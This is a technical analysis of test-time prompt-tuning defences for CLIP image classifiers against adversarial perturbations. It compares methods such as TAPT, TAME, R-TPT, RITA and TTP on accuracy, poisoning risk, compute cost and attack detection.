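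TAME's balance penalty works against the router's purpose because it balances the expert weights for each image separately. If the penalty reached zero on every image, the router would weight the five experts equally every time. Mixtures of experts trained on batches balance the load across many inputs, so each input can still go to a single expert.

The penalties probably have little effect. TAME multiplies them by a factor that grows from zero in proportion to the number of adaptation steps, and the recommended setting is one step. At that step the factor is either zero or a small fraction, depending on whether the code counts steps from zero or one.

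The single step also limits what the experts can add. The gradient for expert $e$ is roughly $\pi_e$ times the gradient for the mixed prompt, so all five gradients point the same way if the views get similar weights. AdamW's first step ignores the size of a gradient, so each expert and the mixture move nearly as far as a single prompt would. TAME can therefore differ from TAPT mainly in where the mixed prompt starts and in how the update changes the router's weights.

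### TAME's gain over TAPT

The next table compares TAPT and TAME with the independent design at ε = 1/255 by average robust accuracy (%) over the eleven datasets from *TAME*. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, and DI is a PGD variant that randomly resizes the image at each step.

| Attack | TAPT, ViT-B/16 | TAME, ViT-B/16 | TAPT, ViT-B/32 | TAME, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.1 | 51.6 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
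| CW | 54.1 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| DI | 50.1 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| AutoAttack | 53.8 | 54.1 | 49.0 | 49.1 |

TAME has a higher average than TAPT in every setting, but only its 3.5-point lead under PGD on ViT-B/16 is large. Under AutoAttack, the lead comes entirely from ImageNet, and TAPT is ahead on the other ten datasets by an average of 0.2 points on ViT-B/16 and 0.3 on ViT-B/32. Both methods also trained their prompts and collected their statistics on ImageNet, so it is the weakest test of whether a defence transfers to new tasks.

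Under PGD on ViT-B/16, TAPT scored higher than TAME on EuroSAT (36.2% versus 26.5%) but lower on Pets (67.5% versus 78.4%).

TAME also used four times as many views as TAPT in this comparison (256 against 64), but the extra views seem to explain little of its lead on ImageNet. A version of TAME with one expert, which is close to TAPT with extra views, reached 51.2% there, compared with TAPT's 50.0%. TAME reached 60.6% with three experts, 61.7% with five, 59.0% with seven and 59.7% with nine. Nobody has published the same test on the other ten datasets, where TAME's overall gain is much smaller.

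TAME's clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 averaged 63.4%, only 0.4 points above that of its starting mixture. The mixture had kept most of CLIP's clean accuracy, unlike TAPT's starting prompt, so the update had little lost accuracy to recover.

TAME's loss ablation on ImageNet gives nearly the opposite result to TAPT's. The starting mixture scored 25.3%, entropy alone raised this to 30.5%, alignment alone to 57.6%, and the two together to 61.7%. However, the rows seem to come from different encoders. Elsewhere in the results, 25.3% is the mixture's score on ViT-B/32, and 61.7% is the full method's score on ViT-B/16, where the mixture starts at 28.0%.

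Even allowing for that mismatch, alignment has a much larger effect in TAME than in TAPT. One possible reason is that TAME computes its means and variances from about 25 selected views, so they are less noisy than TAPT's, which are computed from about six. An experiment that varied only the number of views could test this.

The choice of layers to align matters less. Aligning only layers 2 to 4 gave 61.7%, the same as layers 0 to 6, and aligning all twelve gave 61.1%. Aligning the last two layers gave 59.3%, the lowest of the ranges tested. Features in late layers reflect the image's class more strongly, so an average over all of ImageNet would be a poor target for them.

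On the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, most of the robustness comes from the adversarially trained mixture, which scored 53.8% under PGD before any update and 59.8% after TAME's update. On ViT-B/16, the update doubled the score from 25.7% to 51.6%.

TAME's accuracy falls steeply as the perturbation budget ε grows. With one adaptation step, it averaged 51.6% at ε = 1/255, 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. Using four steps added 1.5 points at the smallest budget and 10.5 at the largest, so a strong perturbation evidently moves the features further than one step can correct.

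The published tests of TAME include no adaptive attack. None of the four attacks in the table targets the router or the test-time update, although the same group had tried attacking TAPT's alignment loss.

### What TAPT borrows from training

TAPT depends on three things prepared in earlier training: the adversarially trained starting prompt, the statistics computed with that prompt, and the statistics computed with a second, ordinarily tuned prompt.

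Wang and colleagues tuned the APT baselines on 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, or 16,000 images. If TAPT starts from the same prompts, as their step-by-step comparison implies, it needs about 50,000 training updates (100 epochs in batches of 32), each with two extra gradient computations for the attack. Kim and Um found that the official TAPT release includes the stored statistics only for ViT-B/16, so a user of another version of CLIP has to repeat the training or do without alignment.

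For their comparison, Kim and Um wanted methods that used only pre-trained CLIP and ordinary augmentations, so they switched off TAPT's trained starting prompt and kept its stored statistics. They ran it on ViT-B/16 with 15 augmented views, under 100 PGD steps at ε = 4/255, and averaged over ten datasets:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 63.7 | 0.0 |
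| TAPT without its trained start | 62.8 | 11.4 |
| Plain ensembling | 61.4 | 20.0 |
| R-TPT | 62.2 | 39.1 |

TAPT kept nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was little more than half that of plain ensembling, which tunes nothing.

The missing start is not the only reason for this low score. The perturbation budget was four times the one behind TAPT's headline results, and even TAME, with its trained mixture and 256 views, reached only 18.3% at that budget. The small number of views also hurts TAPT, because its filter keeps only one or two of 16 images. With two views, the variance is computed from a single difference, and with one view the formula divides by zero. The rerun's prompt also no longer matched the stored statistics, which came from an encoder running with the trained prompts.

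At ε = 1/255 on ViT-B/16, the starting prompt alone reached 22.7% accuracy under PGD, and the full TAPT method reached 48.1%. The test-time update therefore accounts for just over half of the final score, but this share applies only when the update starts from a prompt already trained to resist the attack. The evaluation lacks a comparison of TAPT with and without that trained prompt at the same budget and number of views.

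## Resetting the prompt or carrying it over between images

TAPT restores its starting prompt before each new image, as the original TPT does, so each prediction depends on only one image. A defender could instead keep the tuned prompt for a few images, or never reset it. In stream adaptation, images arrive one at a time and each update starts from the prompt tuned on the previous image, so an image can affect the predictions for later images but not earlier ones. In batch adaptation, the defender tunes one prompt on several images together and then classifies all of them with it, so each image can affect the predictions for all the others in the batch.

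### What earlier images add and how errors build up

For a single test image, the optimiser takes one step using about six selected views. Images from the same source can share a camera, a drawing style or a limited set of classes, and that step cannot pick up everything they have in common.

In *DynaPrompt*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of carrying the prompt over between clean images. They ran TPT on ImageNet-A without resetting the prompt and tracked accuracy over blocks of 200 images. Accuracy matched that of ordinary TPT at first, then fell almost to 0%. An "oracle" version, which used the true labels to skip the update whenever the prediction was wrong, was much more stable and beat TPT with resets. A real defender wouldn't have those labels, but the results show that updates from misclassified images cause the collapse and that updates from correctly classified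 ones help later predictions.

Errors compound when the prompt is carried over between images. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, each update adds 0.3 to the logit lead of whichever class the current prompt favours. Three cat pictures in a row give cats an extra 0.9. A dog picture that CLIP would have classified correctly, with a lead of 0.8, is now classified as a cat, and the update adds another 0.3 in favour of cats. This drift can't be detected from entropy.

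Xiao and colleagues' method, DynaPrompt, keeps a buffer of prompts and tunes only those that pass two tests on the current image. First, the prompt must give lower entropy than a fresh prompt. Second, the probability of its leading class must drop from the original image to the augmented views by at least as much as it does with a fresh prompt. A collapsed prompt fails the second test because it gives the same answer for every input. If no prompt passes, DynaPrompt adds a fresh one.

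The second test looks unsuitable for attacked images. The attack makes the original image and its crops disagree, and a prompt that repairs the original reduces that disagreement. The test would then reject that prompt and select one that leaves the attack intact. Xiao and colleagues designed the method for natural shifts, where this problem does not arise.

### TAPT's reset test

Wang and colleagues varied how often TAPT resets its prompt and measured robust accuracy. The scores from resetting at every image match their results for the independent design on ViT-B/16 under PGD at ε = 1/255.

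| Reset after | ImageNet | Mean of ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| every image | 49.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 images | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| 4 images | 50.7 | 47.9 |
| 8 images | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| 16 images | 51.5 | 46.4 |
| 32 images | 51.6 | 44.5 |
| never | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that less frequent resets can improve robust accuracy, but their results support this only for ImageNet. On the other ten datasets, accuracy is flat up to resetting every four images and then falls, losing 3.4 points at 32.

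The alignment loss probably explains the difference, because its target comes from ImageNet. On ImageNet the target is right, so successive updates reinforce one another and average out the noise from having only six views per image. On flowers or satellite photographs the target is partly wrong. One small step towards it does little harm, but 32 steps can move the prompt up to 32 times as far. A run with the entropy loss alone would test this explanation.

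Without any reset, accuracy falls close to that of random guessing, which is 0.1% on ImageNet and averages about 2% on the other ten datasets. The collapse begins somewhere between 32 images and a full dataset, but Wang and colleagues tested no reset intervals in that range.

### RITA: matching views to descriptions

RITA (robust test-time prompt adaptation), which Zhu and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2026, carries over image features instead of a tuned prompt. The feature cache comes from work on clean images. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) describes an earlier method, TDA, that stores features from past test images and uses their similarity to the current image to refine CLIP's prediction.

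RITA first uses optimal transport to match the image's 64 views to several text descriptions of each class, which a large language model writes. The transport distance for class $k$ is

$$d_k = \min_{T}\; \sum_{n,m} T_{nm}\big(1 - \cos(f_n, g_k^m)\big) - \lambda\, h(T)$$

Here $f_n$ is the feature of view $n$, $g_k^m$ is the feature of description $m$, and $T_{nm}$ is the share of the total weight that the plan sends from view $n$ to description $m$. The plan must split the weight equally among the views and equally among the descriptions. The entropy of the plan, $h(T)$, weighted by $\lambda$, spreads the matching out slightly and makes it fast to compute.

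The following constructed example has four views of an attacked cat picture, two descriptions per class and $\lambda = 0$. The entries are cosine similarities.

| View | Cat, face | Cat, body | Dog, face | Dog, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face crop 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Face crop 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Body crop | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Attacked original | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

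Each description must be matched with two views. For both classes, the plan with the smallest total distance matches the two face crops with the face description and the other two views with the body description. The matched similarities average 0.2825 for cat and 0.275 for dog, so the distances are 0.7175 and 0.725, and RITA picks the class with the smaller distance, "cat". Averaging all eight similarities for each class would give 0.2525 for cat and 0.2625 for dog, and would wrongly pick "dog". Matching helps because a face crop's low similarity to the body description no longer lowers the class's score.

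Optimal transport still gives the attacked original a quarter of the weight in this example, and raising the original's two dog similarities by 0.04 would change the answer to "dog". With 64 views, the original's share falls to 1/64, as in plain averaging. If each class had only one description, there would be nothing to match, and RITA would rank the classes exactly as averaging the logits does. Its advantage therefore depends on having several different descriptions. Consistent with this, accuracy on the DTD texture dataset rose steadily as Zhu and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 4 to 32.

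The role of prompt tuning in RITA is unclear. The settings specify one AdamW step with a learning rate of 0.005, but the published algorithm contains no prompt update.

### RITA's cache

RITA also classifies each view separately and keeps the views whose entropy is at most 0.8. It caches their features under the predicted class. Once a class's cache is full, a new feature replaces the stored one with the highest entropy if its own entropy is lower. For each class, RITA rotates the cached features towards the text features, because CLIP's image and text features occupy different regions of the space. It then computes a second transport distance, from the current views to the rotated features, and adds it to the first with a weight α.

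One detail in RITA's published equations needs checking against the code. A class with an empty cache gets a second distance of zero, the best possible value. If the distance to a filled cache is 0.7 and α is 0.1, every class with stored features is penalized by 0.07, more than nine times the gap between cat and dog in the example. RITA would then tend to predict classes it has not yet seen.

The rotation minimises the distance from every cached feature to one point, the class's average text feature. The best rotation under that objective aligns the average cached feature exactly with the text feature. This erases the cache's information about where the class's images lie and leaves only their spread.

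### RITA's results with and without the cache

Zhu and colleagues tested RITA on eight specialised datasets and on ImageNet and four of its variants. The table shows robust accuracy (%), averaged over the eight datasets unless a row names other datasets. PGD used seven steps.

| Test | Plain averaging | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, PGD, ε = 1/255 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B/32, PGD, ε = 4/255 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
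| ViT-B/16, PGD, ε = 4/255 | 33.8 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| ViT-B/16, CW, ε = 1/255 | 53.1 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| ViT-B/16, DI, ε = 1/255 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| ViT-B/16, PGD, ε = 1/255, ImageNet | 54.4 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| ViT-B/16, PGD, ε = 1/255, four ImageNet variants | 44.7 | 45.7 | 46.2 |

RITA scores highest in every row, but it beats plain averaging by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. R-TPT trails plain averaging even at ε = 4/255, the budget at which Sheng and colleagues found it 7.5 points ahead. The budget therefore cannot explain why the two teams disagree about R-TPT. The remaining explanations are the number of attack steps and how each team made its views.

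RITA's clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 was 62.0%. Zhu and colleagues list undefended CLIP at 53.2%, but Sheng and colleagues reported that figure for ResNet-50 and 61.4% for ViT-B/16, so RITA's real gain is probably less than one percentage point.

The ablation of the cache, on ViT-B/32 at ε = 1/255, gives these accuracies (%):

| Distances in use | Clean, eight datasets | Robust, eight datasets | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet |
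|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions only | 57.0 | 49.4 | 63.9 | 52.3 |
| Cache only | 39.7 | 27.1 | 20.2 | 29.6 |
| Both | 57.9 | 55.0 | 64.8 | 52.7 |

Zhu and colleagues cite the rise from 49.4% to 55.0% as evidence that the cache matters. But in their main results the full method scores 49.7% in the same setting, and 55.0% is its score on UCF101 alone. The 55.0% looks like a copying error, so the cache probably adds about 0.3 points on the eight datasets. On ImageNet it adds 0.4 points, and without it RITA's robust accuracy is 52.3%, the same as plain averaging.

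The test protocol is also ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues state that every method predicts each image independently, without access to other test images, but RITA's cache is designed to carry information between images. If the cache persisted during the tests, RITA used information that was unavailable to R-TPT.

### Poisoning through shared state

An ordinary adversarial attack affects only the system's answer for the image the attacker alters. When a system adapts to many images together, an attacker can submit malicious images that change its answers for other people's unaltered images. This is called test-time poisoning.

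Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that malicious images can make a classifier mislabel another image in the same batch. They tested image classifiers that adapt to batches of 200 images and use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature $z$ to $(z - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch mean and standard deviation. A few extreme images shift both values and so change the features of every other image in the batch. The attacker picks a victim image and a wrong label, then uses PGD to adjust the malicious images until the classifier gives the victim that label.

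On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, ten malicious images produced the attacker's chosen label in at least 92.8% of trials against all six adaptation methods. Five malicious images succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the method. In another test, Wu and colleagues tried to raise the error rate on the untouched images as much as possible. Twenty malicious images raised it from 45.5% to 75.0% for TENT, a method that minimises entropy.

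This attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see the other users' images, and most experiments put no limit on the pixel changes. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker without these advantages, which knows only the model's initial weights, sees only its own images and the model's answers to them, and keeps its pixel changes within a limit. The attacker uses those answers to train a copy of the adapting model, then computes the malicious images on the copy.

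Even the weaker of Su and colleagues' two attacks raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, from 19.7% to 73.9%. The stronger attack raised the error rate of CoTTA, which averages its weights over time and checks predictions across augmented copies of each image, only from 16.5% to 18.1%.

Su and colleagues added protections one at a time to a simple entropy-minimising method. Skipping adaptation on uncertain images cut the error from 73.9% to 35.9% when the malicious images had high entropy, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% when the model was confidently wrong about them. Adding augmentation lowered the two error rates to 20.1% and 24.0%.

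The confidence filters in TAPT and R-TPT resemble the first protection and probably have the same weakness.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published poisoning attack on CLIP prompt tuning. Wang and colleagues cite this risk as their reason for resetting the prompt after every image, but do not test it. Poisoning results on other classifiers transfer only partly, because CLIP's Vision Transformers do not use batch normalisation, which Wu and colleagues' attack mainly exploits. An attacker can still target the parameters that adaptation updates whenever images share a prompt. A prompt that already collapses on clean images is unlikely to withstand such an attack.

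Ordinary adversarial images may be enough to corrupt RITA's cache. Such an image often produces a confident wrong prediction, so its feature would pass the entropy test and enter the cache under the wrong class. Because the cache gives priority to low-entropy features, that feature could displace correct ones and stay there. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy on clean and attacked images separately, so their results do not show how attacked images affect predictions on clean ones.

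### A rule for mixed or untrusted traffic

When images come from different users or an unknown source, the defender should reset both the prompt and the optimiser's running averages after every image, because either would carry information over to the next one. The defender should also not tune one prompt on several users' images or use a shared cache. A server can still process many images in parallel if each has its own prompt.

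In the published tests, this rule lowers robust accuracy by at most 1.7 points on ImageNet and by almost nothing on average across the other ten datasets. It also forgoes the gain from a cache like RITA's, which is probably less than half a point.

If all the images come from one trusted source, resetting the prompt after every four is defensible, although the measured gain was only 0.8 points on ImageNet and none elsewhere. If one of the images is attacked anyway, it can affect at most the next three before the reset.

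## Counting the cost of each query

Plain CLIP encodes one image per query and reuses its stored text features. A defence that tunes the prompt for each image also has to encode augmented views of the image and run the text encoder several times for every class.

### The parts of a text-prompt update

For $V$ views, counting the original image, and $C$ classes, R-TPT does the following work:

1. It encodes the $V$ views with the image encoder.
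2. It runs the text encoder on the $C$ class prompts and keeps the intermediate values.
3. It passes the gradient of the loss back through the text encoder to the four prompt vectors.
4. It updates the vectors and runs the text encoder on all $C$ prompts again.
5. It compares the stored image features with the new text features, which takes almost no time.

The backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, because only the prompt needs a gradient, not the encoder's weights. Each class therefore takes about as much compute as three text encodings.

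A text encoding is much cheaper than an image encoding. Both of ViT-B/16's encoders have 12 layers, and the work per layer grows roughly with the number of vectors times the square of their length. The image encoder handles 197 vectors of length 768, and the text encoder handles 77 of length 512, so one image encoding takes about as much arithmetic as six text encodings. Measured in image encodings, the total is roughly

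$$\text{cost} \approx V + \frac{3C}{6} = V + \frac{C}{2}$$

SS-TPT does the same text computation, but it also encodes a weakly altered copy of each of its 16 views, for 32 image encodings in total. That is half of R-TPT's 64, but twice what R-TPT would need with 16 views. The table shows the formula's results for four datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | R-TPT, 64 views | R-TPT, 16 views | SS-TPT, 16 views and 16 copies |
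|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 | 69 | 21 | 37 |
| DTD | 47 | 88 | 40 | 56 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 115 | 67 | 83 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 564 | 516 | 532 |

With 64 views, the text encoder needs more arithmetic than the image encoder once there are more than about 128 classes. On ImageNet, cutting the views from 64 to 16 reduces the total arithmetic by less than a tenth.

If a defender resets the prompt after every image, the first text pass always uses the same starting prompt and class names, so a server could run it once and keep the intermediate values. This would cut the text work by about a third but occupy memory permanently.

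Skipping the update removes all the text-encoder computation. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested this on a larger CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. Over eight datasets, reliability-weighted averaging without tuning reached 61.6% robust and 75.4% clean accuracy, while the full R-TPT reached 61.9% and 75.7%. With 1,000 classes, the update would add the compute of about 500 extra image encodings and raise each measure by about 0.3 points.

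### Why a visual prompt needs the images again

The image features from step 1 remain valid after a text-prompt update, but not after a visual-prompt update, which changes every one of them.

TAPT encodes 64 views to select about six, passes a gradient back through the image encoder for those six, and encodes the test image again with the new prompt. That comes to at least 71 image encodings. If TAPT also averaged the predictions of all 64 views, it would have to encode them all again, for a total of about 134.

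TAPT's visual-only design can reuse stored text features, so the compute it needs barely depends on the number of classes. Wang and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds of extra time per image for it, against 0.166 and 0.165 seconds for the two designs that also tune text vectors. The additional 0.07 seconds probably comes from the text passes.

TTP, which tunes padding around the image, requires similar computation. It must encode the views again after changing the padding, but it never has to compute new text features.

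### Reported times

The table gives published times in seconds per image, including measurements from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR, 2026), a test-time defence that runs much faster on clean images than on attacked ones.

| Source | GPU and dataset | Plain CLIP | R-TPT | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | RTX 3090, UCF101 | – | 0.58 (64 views), 0.28 (32), 0.20 (16) | – |
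| Wang and colleagues | A100 | – | – | TAPT: 0.095 to 0.166 extra |
| Kim and Um | A100, Caltech101 | 0.43 | 1.67 (63 views plus the original) | SS-TPT: 0.74 |
| *TTP* | A100, DTD | 0.0057 | 0.27 | TTP: 0.0060 clean, 0.097 attacked |
| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* | RTX 4090 | 0.0034 | 0.176 | CSR: 0.0042 clean, 0.026 attacked |

These figures cannot be used to rank the defences across papers, because the time reported for R-TPT alone varies almost tenfold, from 0.176 to 1.67 seconds. The choice of GPU does not explain this variation, since Kim and Um measured 1.58 seconds for R-TPT on DTD with an A100, while the TTP team measured 0.27 seconds on the same dataset and GPU model.

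The gap is wider for plain CLIP, at 0.40 seconds in Kim and Um's measurements against 0.0057. The versions of CLIP may differ, since Kim and Um used ResNet-50 by default, but that would not make a single prediction 70 times slower. Their timing evidently includes a large fixed overhead, such as reading and preparing the image.

Comparisons within Kim and Um's table are safer, but the overhead distorts the ratios there too. SS-TPT is 2.3 times as fast as R-TPT in total time. After subtracting the 0.43 seconds that plain CLIP takes, SS-TPT adds 0.31 seconds and R-TPT adds 1.24, four times as much.

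Much of the added time seems to come from making the views. In the same test, plain ensembling with 63 augmented views and no tuning took 1.38 seconds. Each view therefore added about 15 milliseconds, more than twice as long as a complete CLIP prediction took in the TTP measurements on the same GPU model. The bottleneck is probably AugMix, which usually runs on the CPU, one image at a time.

Sheng and colleagues' times also point to this. Going from 64 views to 16 cut R-TPT's time by 66% and lowered robust accuracy by one point (0.2 points at 32 views). By the formula, the arithmetic should have fallen by only about 42%, or less if the model was ViT-B/32, as seems likely, because that encoder needs less arithmetic per image. A defender who wants a faster system should therefore time the augmentation separately before changing the tuning step.

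In Kim and Um's results, R-TPT took 0.22 seconds longer than the original TPT with the same number of views, although its reliability weights need almost no arithmetic. The implementation may be encoding all the views again after the update, which text-prompt tuning does not require. This is worth checking in the code.

### Memory

Kim and Um measured peak GPU memory on Caltech101 with 15 augmented views:

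| Method | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 893 |
| Plain ensembling | 941 |
| TPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT | 2,355 each |
| TAPT | 3,649 |

They attribute the rise for the prompt-tuning methods to the optimiser's stored state, but that state takes only a few kilobytes, because Adam keeps two numbers for each of the roughly 2,000 prompt parameters.

The extra 1.4 GB more plausibly holds the intermediate values that the text encoder keeps for the backward pass. Caltech101 has 101 class prompts of 77 vectors, each with 512 entries, and the encoder has 12 layers. Storing one copy of these vectors at every layer takes about 48 million numbers, or 0.19 GB at four bytes each, and each layer keeps several arrays as large as its copy.

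On this account, memory depends far more on the number of classes than on the number of views. TPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT have the same peak memory even though SS-TPT encodes twice as many images, and the 15 additional views in plain ensembling add only 48 MB. Using fewer views, as Kim and Um suggest, would therefore save little memory. Processing the classes in smaller groups should save more but would take longer. On ImageNet, the stored values would take about 14 GB if they grow in proportion to the number of classes.

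The TAPT figure is hard to compare with the others because Kim and Um label the table as ResNet-50 results but state that they ran TAPT only on ViT-B/16.

### Detecting suspicious images

Most images that reach a real system are probably clean, so adapting to every image wastes nearly all of the computation. A defence can avoid this by testing each image first and adapting only to those that look attacked.

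TTP adds a border of fixed pixels, 32 wide by default, and measures the cosine similarity between the image's features with and without the border. If the similarity is above 0.8, TTP classifies the image with plain CLIP. Otherwise, it treats the image as attacked and adapts. The test requires one additional image encoding.

With ViT-B/32 and attacks at ε = 4/255, *TTP* reports an average detection accuracy of 98.5% with a black border, 98.7% with a white one, and 95.8% with random border pixels. With a black border, accuracy was lowest on DTD (95.7%) and Flowers102 (95.8%). Accuracy peaked at a threshold of 0.8 on every dataset.

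The detector has trouble when the object fills almost the whole picture. The attack still disturbs the encoder's attention, but the attention stays inside the object, so the features change too little when TTP adds the border.

TTP barely lowers clean accuracy, which averaged 62.4% over three versions of CLIP, compared with 62.6% without a defence. Running the original TPT on the images that pass the detector raised clean accuracy to 63.2%, but this requires a prompt update for nearly every query, which removes most of the saving in computation.

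Malik and colleagues add uniform random noise of up to 24/255 to the image, instead of a border, and measure how far the image's feature moves, which they call drift. If the drift exceeds 0.85, the gate activates a defence. This test also needs one extra image encoding.

Malik and colleagues' rule reverses the one used by test-time counterattack (TTC), a 2025 defence that adds its own small perturbation to push an attacked image's feature away from where the attack left it. TTC selects images whose features move unusually little under weak noise. Malik and colleagues found that attacked images are indeed slightly more stable than clean ones under weak noise, but much less stable under strong noise, where the two groups are easier to separate.

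TTC's test wrongly selected more than 25% of clean images for defence, while the drift gate let 90.34% of clean images skip it. Replacing the test with the gate raised TTC's clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and barely changed its robust accuracy, which went from 69.7% to 69.6%. Undefended CLIP scored 76.1% on clean images, so the remaining false alarms still lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

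Combining drift gating with R-TPT does not save time, because the gate decides only whether to apply a counterattack first, and R-TPT then runs on every image. The combination raised robust accuracy from 61.9% to 72.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.1%.

Drift gating also fails on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, where clean and attacked features drift by similar amounts. It therefore cannot speed up a system that already has a robust image encoder. The attacks behind all these detection rates were computed on undefended CLIP and were not designed to evade the drift test.

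### What a missed attack costs

When the detector misses an attacked image, plain CLIP classifies it, and its answer is almost always wrong at ε = 4/255. If the detector misses a share $m$ of attacked images and the defence correctly classifies a share $r$ of the rest, robust accuracy is about $(1-m)\,r$.

The formula estimates the drift gate's miss rate. TTC's robust accuracy was 70.9% without a gate and 69.6% with the drift gate, a ratio of 0.982. Malik and colleagues also gated a defence that moves an image's feature towards the average feature of its noisy copies. At that defence's strongest setting, gating lowered robust accuracy from 73.9% to 72.6%, which gives the same ratio. The gate evidently misses about 2% of attacked images.

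At that rate, detection is a minor source of errors. TTP's robust accuracy on ViT-B/16 is 42.9%, so it misclassifies about 57 of every 100 attacked images. Perhaps one or two of those are missed detections, and the rest are misclassified despite going through the full defence.

A poor detector can make the defence useless, though. In the TTP experiments, TTC reached only 4.5% robust accuracy on ViT-B/16, which the TTP paper attributes mainly to TTC's detector. In Malik and colleagues' tests on the DataComp model, TTC's robust accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with the same detector than with no detector, so it caught nearly every attacked image there. A detector that works on one version of CLIP may therefore fail on another.

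### Mean cost when 1% of images are attacked

Let $t_0$ be the time for an image that passes the detector, $t_1$ the extra time for an image the detector selects, $\pi$ the share of attacked images and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The mean time per query is

$$t_0 + \big[\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f\big]\,t_1$$

On an A100, TTP took 6.0 milliseconds for a clean image and 97 for an attacked one, so $t_1$ is 91 milliseconds. With perfect detection and $\pi = 0.01$, the mean time per image is 6.0 + 0.01 × 91, or 6.9 milliseconds. R-TPT took 270 milliseconds for every image in the same test.

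False alarms can outnumber detected attacks, because clean images are 99 times as common as attacked ones. If the detector misclassifies 1.5% of each group, it selects 1.49% of the stream by mistake and 0.99% correctly, so three in five of the images it selects are clean. The table extends the calculation to a gate that skips R-TPT entirely, using the drift gate's error rates and the timings from the TTP paper. Nobody has published a test of that combination, so its row is an estimate.

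| System | Share of images adapted | Mean time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0% | 5.7 |
| TTP, perfect detection | 1.0% | 6.9 |
| TTP, 1.5% errors in both groups | 2.5% | 8.2 |
| Drift gate in front of R-TPT | 10.5% | 34 |
| R-TPT on every image | 100% | 270 |

TTP's measured time for clean images may leave out false alarms. It is only 0.3 milliseconds above plain CLIP's, while a false-alarm rate of 1% would by itself add 0.9 milliseconds. Yet the detector was wrong on about 4% of the DTD images. Either nearly all of those errors were missed attacks, or the timing covered only images that the detector classified correctly. The first explanation would mean that the detector missed almost 9% of the attacked images, if there were equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

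Published averages often correspond to attack rates far above 1%. CSR's reported mean of 15.17 milliseconds is the plain average of its clean and attacked times, so it applies when 50% of images are attacked. At 1%, the mean would be 4.4 milliseconds. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a newer defence that corrects only suspicious images, reports 3.56 milliseconds for detection, 53.94 for correction and a mean of 30.56, which also fits an attack rate of 50%. At 1%, and without false alarms, its mean would be 4.1 milliseconds.

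Malik and colleagues picked a threshold of 0.85 because it gave the best average of clean and robust accuracy, which weights the two equally. If only 1% of images are attacked, a higher threshold would avoid many false alarms but miss a few more attacks. It may be the better choice unless a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

That difference in harm is also the main reason to run a defence on such a stream, because overall accuracy barely differs. With 1% of images attacked, the ViT-B/16 accuracies from *TTP* give an overall accuracy of 60.8% for plain CLIP, 60.9% for R-TPT and 61.0% for TTP.

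Selective adaptation lets an attacker slow the service for everyone by sending many attacked images, because TTP takes about 16 times as long on an attacked image as on a clean one. An operator should limit adapted queries per user or keep enough capacity to handle the slower queries.

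## Comparing the results with other defences

R-TPT averages 33.1% robust accuracy in *ATAC* and 60.4% in *Backdoor as Probe*. Both figures can be right because the two papers used different encoders, attacks and datasets. Some of these differences shift every score up or down, but others change which defence performs best. Unless noted otherwise, the attackers in these tests computed their perturbations on the encoder without the test-time defence.

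### What has to match before two scores are comparable

R-TPT's accuracy under attack varies with the encoder. On the same eight datasets, under 100 PGD steps at ε = 4/255, Sheng and colleagues measured 36.6% on ViT-B/32, 41.2% on ViT-B/16 and 51.4% on the larger ViT-L/14. Results in the same table can also come from different encoders without being labelled as such. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, compare defences on ViT-B/32 but ran TAPT on ViT-B/16.

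In the same paper, strengthening the attack from one PGD step at ε = 1/255 to 100 steps at 4/255 cut the accuracy of the counterattack defence TTC on Caltech101 from 78.8% to 26.3%.

Two papers can use different versions of a dataset under the same name. Undefended ViT-B/32 classified 91.4% of clean Caltech101 images correctly in Sheng and colleagues' test, 85.7% in *ATAC* and 82.3% in *Backdoor as Probe*. These tests involve no attack or defence, so the gap must come from the images, the class names or the preprocessing. The first thing to compare between two papers is therefore the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP.

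**Choice of datasets.** On ViT-B/16 at ε = 1/255, the defence from *Backdoor as Probe* averages 52.3% over 16 datasets and R-TPT averages 51.2%. Without EuroSAT (satellite images) and PCAM (tissue samples), R-TPT is ahead, with 54.1% against 53.0%. PCAM has only two classes, and undefended CLIP scores 48.4% on its clean images, which is no better than guessing.

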